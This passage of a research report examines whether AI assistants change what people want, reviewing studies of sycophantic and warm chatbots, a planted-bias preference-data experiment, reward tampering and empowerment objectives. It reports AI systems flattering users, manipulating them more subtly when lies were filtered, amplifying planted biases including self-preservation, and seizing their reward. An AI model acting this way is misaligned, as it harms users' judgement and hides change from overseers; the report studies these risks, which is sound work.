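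OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The incident is evidence about how the assistant changed, but OpenAI published no measurements of what its users wanted before and after. A few days would also have left little time for their wants to change.

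### A model that shapes its own preference data

An assistant can also distort the record of what people want without changing what they want. Annotators usually compare answers from the model being trained, and their choices show which answer they prefer but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) investigate what happens when a model's better answers also share some unwanted feature.

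They deliberately created such a model. When a prompt contained the words "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of people gave similar results, at 36% and 1.3%.

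A reward model learns from such pairs by giving each answer a score, r, so that

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference. When Hahm and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs of otherwise similar answers, it scored the one mentioning AI higher 77% of the time. In a similar comparison, GPT-4.1, the judge the reward model was imitating, had favoured the answer without the word 79% of the time.

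Training the assistant on this data raised the proportion of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised the proportion from 20% to 60% without further training. The same selection method amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. The method even worked with outside reward models that had no preference for the word "AI", because the answers containing that word were better.

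The remedies reduced the bias but also limited the gains in quality. Two reward models designed to resist such errors held biased answers to 59% and 67%, but the trained assistant beat its original version in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, it won more than 90%, but all its answers were biased.

Despite the paper's title, nobody's wants change in this experiment, and the model doesn't need to plan anything. Training increased the bias, but the researchers had deliberately linked bias to answer quality. When they made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias didn't grow. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

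### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a change in what real people want. It distinguishes liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more strongly while enjoying it less.

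The researchers made a language model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from its internal activity. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

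In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Their desire for future AI companionship was also nearly 6 points stronger at the end of the month, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this desire a month later. Four weeks with a warm version didn't measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

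This is good evidence for the third link, that a system changes what real people want. Kirk and colleagues assigned the warm assistants at random and measured participants' desire for companionship before and after. However, this desire was a stated intention rather than a choice with something at stake. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their assistant, but the proportion didn't differ significantly between warm and cold versions overall.

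About 23% of participants, counting those who talked to cold versions, came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Warm versions caused this in about one additional person in every 23, or one in 11 when people also discussed personal topics with them.

The result for the fourth link depends on which score the company uses. Someone who wants more of an experience while enjoying it less is easier to bring back but harder to please. A company that rewarded return visits would therefore have more reason to make its assistant warm than one that rewarded enjoyment measured after a month.

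The trial provides no direct evidence about the fifth link, because the researchers set the warmth themselves. They also tested 100 other models and found that newer ones were generally warmer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, while warmth was most appealing at about 0.5. Training on ratings could explain this trend, but so could companies' deliberate choices about personality.

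### Flattery and changed judgements

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or one that didn't endorse their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

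The main change was in how people judged their own conduct. They were also less willing to make amends, which is closer to a change in what they wanted, but that may have been because they believed they had nothing to apologise for. Part of the difference may also have come from the other assistant, if it led people to question themselves.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one, to separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

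Findings on political opinions are also mixed. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite a study by Rathje and others in which flattering conversations made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. In their own experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of an assistant, and the version had no significant effect on how often participants changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

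Naveed and Fain also found that users rated an assistant told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But making the ordinary assistant more flattering didn't significantly improve its ratings. The ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. Training on ratings like these would push a frank assistant towards agreement, but would do little to make an ordinary one more flattering.

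Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, giving their wants more time to change. Participants usually preferred to seek personal advice from friends and family over their assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering assistant than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

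Their wishes had therefore shifted towards a source of advice that can very easily supply agreement. This is close to what the fourth link requires, but the study doesn't establish that they became easier for the assistant to satisfy. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, while other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the month went on. The results may differ because one trial tested agreement and the other tested warmth.

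In all these experiments, the researchers instructed the assistants to flatter, so none of the experiments shows that training on ratings caused the effects on people. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A company that let users choose would supply a lot of flattery even if it never trained on their ratings.

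### How people rate distorted conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has looked for such effects in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values.

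Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users usually asked for the assistant's verdict or validation themselves, and the assistant distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts.

Fewer cases showed signs that a distortion had actually occurred (0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions). The researchers found no case in this sample where someone had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. But they examined each conversation separately and relied on what the user said in it, so a gradual change in what someone wants would probably not show up, especially if the person was happy with it.

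In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. They also did so when they had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, often because the users expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings to influence that they notice and dislike, but not to influence that they accept.

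This comparison doesn't show that distortion caused the higher ratings, because the conversations differed in other ways and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern held across subjects, from personal matters to technical ones.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would encourage such answers. Anthropic had trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated up to 32 replies to each and picked the reply the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies didn't substantially change the proportion of chosen replies that risked distorting the user's judgement, whereas the simulated ratings in Williams and colleagues' experiment had pushed the assistant towards distortion.

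Among rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. But the people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the researchers couldn't determine how much the models had contributed.

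## How far the recommender record carries over to more capable AI

People who expect more capable AI to tamper with its beneficiaries can hold that view even if today's recommenders don't do so. They argue that if changing what someone wants raises a system's score on its objective, a more capable system is more likely to discover this and has more ways to act on it. A weak system may never discover it, so on this view, a recommender's failure to change anyone is little evidence about a more capable successor with the same objective.

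### The argument from incentives

Russell argues that a machine built to satisfy human preferences might change them to make them easier to satisfy, and cites click-through optimization as an existing case. In a 2024 paper co-written with Russell, Carroll and colleagues make the same claim about any AI trained in a straightforward way to satisfy people's future preferences. They cite clickbait and flattering chat assistants as the kind of influence their theory leads one to expect. These examples are modest support, since reallyeli's simpler explanation also predicts clickbait. The claim depends mostly on the theory, especially Theorem 1, under which influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the AI can bring about a more rewarding state of mind.

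The paper also gives practical reasons for worry. A developer who wants an AI to change people in a particular way can reward the change, and companies already do something like this when they reward engagement and purchases. Training an AI not to change people as a side effect is much harder. The paper's examples also assume designers who care only about users' welfare, whereas real companies face economic pressures that often conflict with it.

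Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument about capability in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that supplies its reward. They compare the AI to a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish. Once grown, the bear realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and has no more reason to do tricks. An AI's reward is a number in computer memory. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the learner can't change this number directly, but an AI that understood and controlled its own computer could overwrite it and collect the maximum reward at every step. Under what Bengio and colleagues call mild assumptions, this is the best policy for long-term reward.

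They also appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose what we want usually rises with something we can measure. Pushing up the measure helps at first, but with enough pressure the measure keeps rising while the thing we want declines. A more capable optimizer can push harder, so it is more likely to pass the point where the decline begins.

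Only part of this carries over to beneficiary tampering. A trained bear that takes the fish for itself no longer depends on the trainer's wishes, but it doesn't change them. Similarly, an AI that pursued only its recorded reward might lose interest in changing people once it could write the record itself. If so, beneficiary tampering would become less likely at very high levels of capability, but this isn't reassuring, because the AI would no longer depend on what people want. An AI that pursued the actual satisfaction of a person's preferences would still have a reason to change the person, because doing so would make the preferences easier to satisfy, while overwriting the record would not help satisfy them.

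A trained system also may not pursue its score at all. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Bengio and colleagues present this as a danger because a correct objective had produced the wrong goal. The example also weakens forecasts that predict a system's behavior from its training objective, because a system that has learned some other goal may not find the strategy that would maximize its score, whether that strategy is helpful or harmful.

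### Objections and answers

Much of the documented harm from recommender systems comes from optimizing for clicks, which a care objective need not do. Twitter's algorithm selected political tweets that people engaged with but didn't want. A system scored on what people want would not have been rewarded for showing those tweets.

An AI scored on what people want gains directly from changing what they want, even if they do nothing differently. Designers could avoid this by choosing one fixed standard, such as what the person would want with full information and time to reflect. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward, and don't object to it where the choice leads to good behaviour. But data can't settle which standard is right, and the AI may still push people away from it. For example, if Derek's ambition were the privileged standard, an AI that served it would make him a poet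 who hates poetry.

Another objection is that designers can predict a recommender's influence and penalize it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that designers estimate how a recommender would change people before releasing it. The designers would then compare the estimate with a list of "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, such as those that would occur with random recommendations. If a recommender's effects fell far outside the list, they would investigate it or penalize it in training. The method doesn't require anyone to define a good change. It will sometimes flag harmless systems, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

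The method works less well for an assistant than for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders will be enough to predict how people will respond to an untried one. A new recommender mostly rearranges a familiar catalogue, but an assistant writes new sentences, and the most effective thing it could say to someone may be unlike anything in the records. Goodhart's law also applies to the penalty, because a capable system can score better by finding changes that the estimate misses. In the booking experiment, the assistant similarly turned to subtler manipulation when the researchers filtered out blatant lies.

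Designers of assistants have some advantages over designers of recommenders. They can read what the assistant said, which is more informative than a list of videos, and they can use other AI systems to check it. Bengio and colleagues propose one such system as a guardrail. It would have no goals of its own, and would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. To use it against beneficiary tampering, though, someone would first have to specify which changes in a person count as harm.

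### Better service against faster steering

Freitas-Groff expected a recommender to gain more from serving existing tastes than from changing them. A more capable AI would presumably serve those tastes better, but it would also be better at steering people towards new ones.

A simple example, which is this report's own and uses invented numbers, shows how the two compete. An AI has T steps. If it serves the person's existing wants, it earns s at every step. If it steers the person towards new wants, it earns nothing for k steps and then r at every step. Serving therefore earns sT, and steering earns r(T − k). As long as r is greater than s, steering wins when

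T > rk / (r − s).

| What has changed | s | r | k | T | Serving earns | Steering earns | Steering wins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 10 | **6** | 5.4 | 12 steps |
| Longer horizon | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 100 | 60 | **86.4** | 12 steps |
| Better service | 0.88 | 0.9 | 4 | 100 | **88** | 86.4 | 180 steps |
| Faster steering | 0.88 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 88 | **89.1** | 45 steps |

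Each row after the first makes the AI more capable in some way, and each time the better strategy changes. Whether more capable AI will tamper more or have no need to tamper therefore depends on which abilities improve fastest. Data on current recommenders can't tell us which abilities those will be, even if they show that serving is the better strategy today.

If service becomes so good that s reaches r, steering is never the better strategy, however long the horizon. This is most plausible for wants that an AI can satisfy completely, such as the wish for an accurate translation. Other wants can be satisfied only partly or not at all. Nobody can bring back a dead parent or make a former partner return, and Alice wants to be healthy without giving up fast food. The incentive to steer should be greatest in cases like these, where people also tend to be vulnerable. These cases are also hard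 to judge, because a good therapist often helps a grieving person to want something else.

The example assumes that steering brings an initial loss, as it did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. In a conversation, there may be no such loss. If a soothing remark pleases Alice immediately and also weakens her wish to eat well, k is zero. Steering then scores higher over any horizon if r is greater than s, so making the AI myopic would offer no protection.

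### What changes between a recommender and a care-optimizing AI

| | Typical recommender | Care-optimizing AI | Effect on the risk of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clicks, watch time, return visits | Satisfied preferences, achieved goals or wellbeing | Lower for use that people regret, higher if their current wants set the standard |
| Horizon | One response to many visits | Potentially years | Higher for slow changes, lower where later harm reduces the score |
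| Means of influence | Choosing and ordering existing items | Conversation, advice and action on the person's behalf | Higher, though the same means improve service |
| Model of the person | Mostly records of behaviour | Also what people say about their plans, reasons and fears | Higher for targeted influence, lower for mistakes about what they want |
| Oversight | Usage figures, surveys and experiments | The same, plus readable conversations | Lower if someone checks them, higher if overseers rely on users' satisfaction |

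The clearest difference between recommenders and more capable AI is how they can influence people. Evidence that changing a feed leaves political opinions unchanged is only weak reassurance about a system that can answer each person's doubts individually. The experiments with warm and flattering assistants are more relevant to such a system, and the month-long trial of warmth did change how much people wanted an AI companion.

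A better model of the person helps with both strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students with identical click records but different interests. An assistant could learn how their interests differ by asking them, which would keep it from serving the wrong want. But an accurate model also made the laboratory adversary effective.

The recommender record may be most misleading about oversight. We know about many of the harms of engagement-driven feeds because people kept using feeds that didn't satisfy them. An AI that had successfully made its users easier to satisfy would leave no such gap between use and satisfaction. To detect the change, overseers would need a record of what users wanted beforehand, or a comparison with similar people who had used a different system.

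### Three things an AI could care about

"Care" can mean several objectives, which depend on a person's wants in different ways. Researchers have trained AI helpers, mostly in simple grid worlds, to achieve another agent's goal or to give that agent more options. Companies train chat assistants partly on how satisfied people say they are.

Reported satisfaction is the measure most open to an AI's influence. It depends on what the person wants and on their beliefs, mood and willingness to say something nice, and an AI can raise it by changing any of these.

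An AI could instead be rewarded for helping someone achieve the goal it infers from their behavior. This sounds safer, but if the AI keeps updating its inference, its task gets easier when the person gives up a difficult goal for an easy one. Fixing the goal at the start avoids this, but may hold the person to an aim they have outgrown.

An AI can also fail to infer what a person wants even when those wants don't change. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person surrounded by four heavy blocks in the middle of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know the person's goal. When the assistant considered two possible goals and one was correct, the person always reached it. Success fell to 55% when neither was correct, and to 50% when the assistant considered every square a possible goal. The assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person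 then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither moved again.

Du and colleagues therefore tried an objective that leaves goals out. Empowerment measures how much control someone's actions give them over what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

A is a sequence of T actions the person could take from state s, S_T is the state where they end up, and I measures how much the actions reveal about that final state. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, including ways this person would never choose. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person could reach. An assistant trained to increase empowerment freed the person in every trial. The person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2.6 when the assistant was choosing between two goals, one of which was right.

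The formula for empowerment doesn't include preferences, so someone who comes to love staying at home has the same empowerment as before, as long as they can still leave.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also reward a helper for increasing another agent's options, but their measure of options depends partly on that agent's preferences. To let the helper learn by watching, without a simulator of the world, they estimate options from what the other agent, called the leader, tends to do. Their simplest measure is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is highest when every action is equally likely. Suppose someone facing two doors takes the left one 90% of the time because they prefer what is behind it. The entropy is about 0.47 bits. If they stopped caring which door they took, it would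 rise to 1 bit, although the doors would be the same. A helper with this objective could therefore gain by making people indifferent. This is nearly the reverse of Russell's fear, since the objective would reward making people less predictable. The helper could not do this in the experiments, because Franzmeyer and colleagues fixed the leader's policy before training the helper.

Even an AI that aims only to empower someone still has some incentive to change what they want. If it adds up their empowerment over many years, its score depends on what they go on to do, which depends on what they want. A woman who wants to enter a convent, for example, will give up many options, so the AI could raise its score by persuading her to want something else. This isn't beneficiary tampering in the strict sense, because her new wants needn't be easier to satisfy.

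Counting options also ignores which ones matter. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a short look-ahead, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have few places to go inside. A longer look-ahead prevented this if the helper also gave enough weight to the future. But when they tested Du and colleagues' method in the same corridor, the helper left the entrance clear with a one-step look-ahead and blocked it with a look-ahead of three or twelve steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the practical version of the method partly counts the helper's own options.

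The harm can also fall on people other than the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated many grid worlds containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. Helping the user reduced the bystander's control over their own future in 27% to 96% of these worlds. The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective, its capability and the layout.

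Two of the three objectives, reported satisfaction and inferred goals, depend on preferences that the AI could change. The third, the number of options people have, doesn't depend on preferences if it counts what people could do and ignores what they tend to do. But it doesn't distinguish an option someone treasures from one they would never use, which is a serious limitation for an AI meant to care for people.

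### Changes people welcome

Teachers try to interest people in things they once found dull, and therapists help patients stop wanting things that hurt them. People would want an AI tutor to change its pupils' interests too, and Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main purpose of an AI designed for such work. They cite Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change on why it is difficult to say which influence is acceptable. The standard that Alice's assistant failed, even though she was satisfied, comes from the same line of thought. That standard is whether people can direct and correct changes in their own values.

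Under this standard, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. A student can argue with a teacher, check what the teacher says and drop the course. A therapy patient has usually asked for help with the want that the therapy is meant to change. The standard fits these cases well, but it is harder to apply to an AI that people consult about everything, because they may also use the AI to decide whether they have changed for the better.

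Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such ideas into limits on what an AI may do. They object that Carroll and colleagues' rule, which gives every version of the person a veto, would often recommend doing nothing. They would instead let the AI pursue the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
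- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person shouldn't strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect the person's preferences shouldn't grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open, including their ability to revise their beliefs and values.

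Alice's case is a good test of the list, although Kanwal and Tran don't apply it to her. The assistant would meet the standard of reflective endorsement, because the formula uses her final preferences and she ends up satisfied. This is the same weakness that gives an AI so much freedom when it is judged by the final self. Inner coherence might even count in the assistant's favour, because Alice's craving conflicts with her concern for her health, and soothing away the concern removes the conflict as surely as helping her keep to her diet would. The assistant would violate epistemic integrity if it told her something false about fast food, but not if it only made her stop worrying. Keeping her options open matters most when the AI is unsure what she wants, and by the end she has made that quite clear.

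That leaves bounded influence. Let θ_t stand for the person's preferences at time t. Kanwal and Tran compare their expected value under the AI's policy, π, with the expected value under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ(t) below one limit at every step and its sum over the whole period below another. This could stop the assistant, if someone sets the limits low enough. But distance has no direction, so an AI that helped an alcoholic to stop wanting drink could use up as much of its allowance as one that taught a teetotaller to crave it. The formula also compares averages. An AI that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes might not register at all.

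How much change the framework allows therefore depends largely on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor rather than with no teaching, so that it could change a pupil about as much as a tutor would. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's present course already involves addiction or violence. Choosing a baseline means deciding in advance how much and what kind of change is normal for the activity. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this is a value judgement, and they leave the limits and the method of measurement for later research. Their framework makes it easier to see what designers must decide, but it is untested, and designers still have to make those decisions themselves.

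Unlike beneficiary tampering, good teaching also tends to make people harder to please. Someone who takes music lessons may start to hear wrong notes in recordings they used to enjoy, and someone who learns about nutrition may become more selective about food. People often value such changes anyway. An AI scored on satisfaction would have a reason to avoid teaching them these things, and a person whose standards stayed low as a result would show no sign of change.
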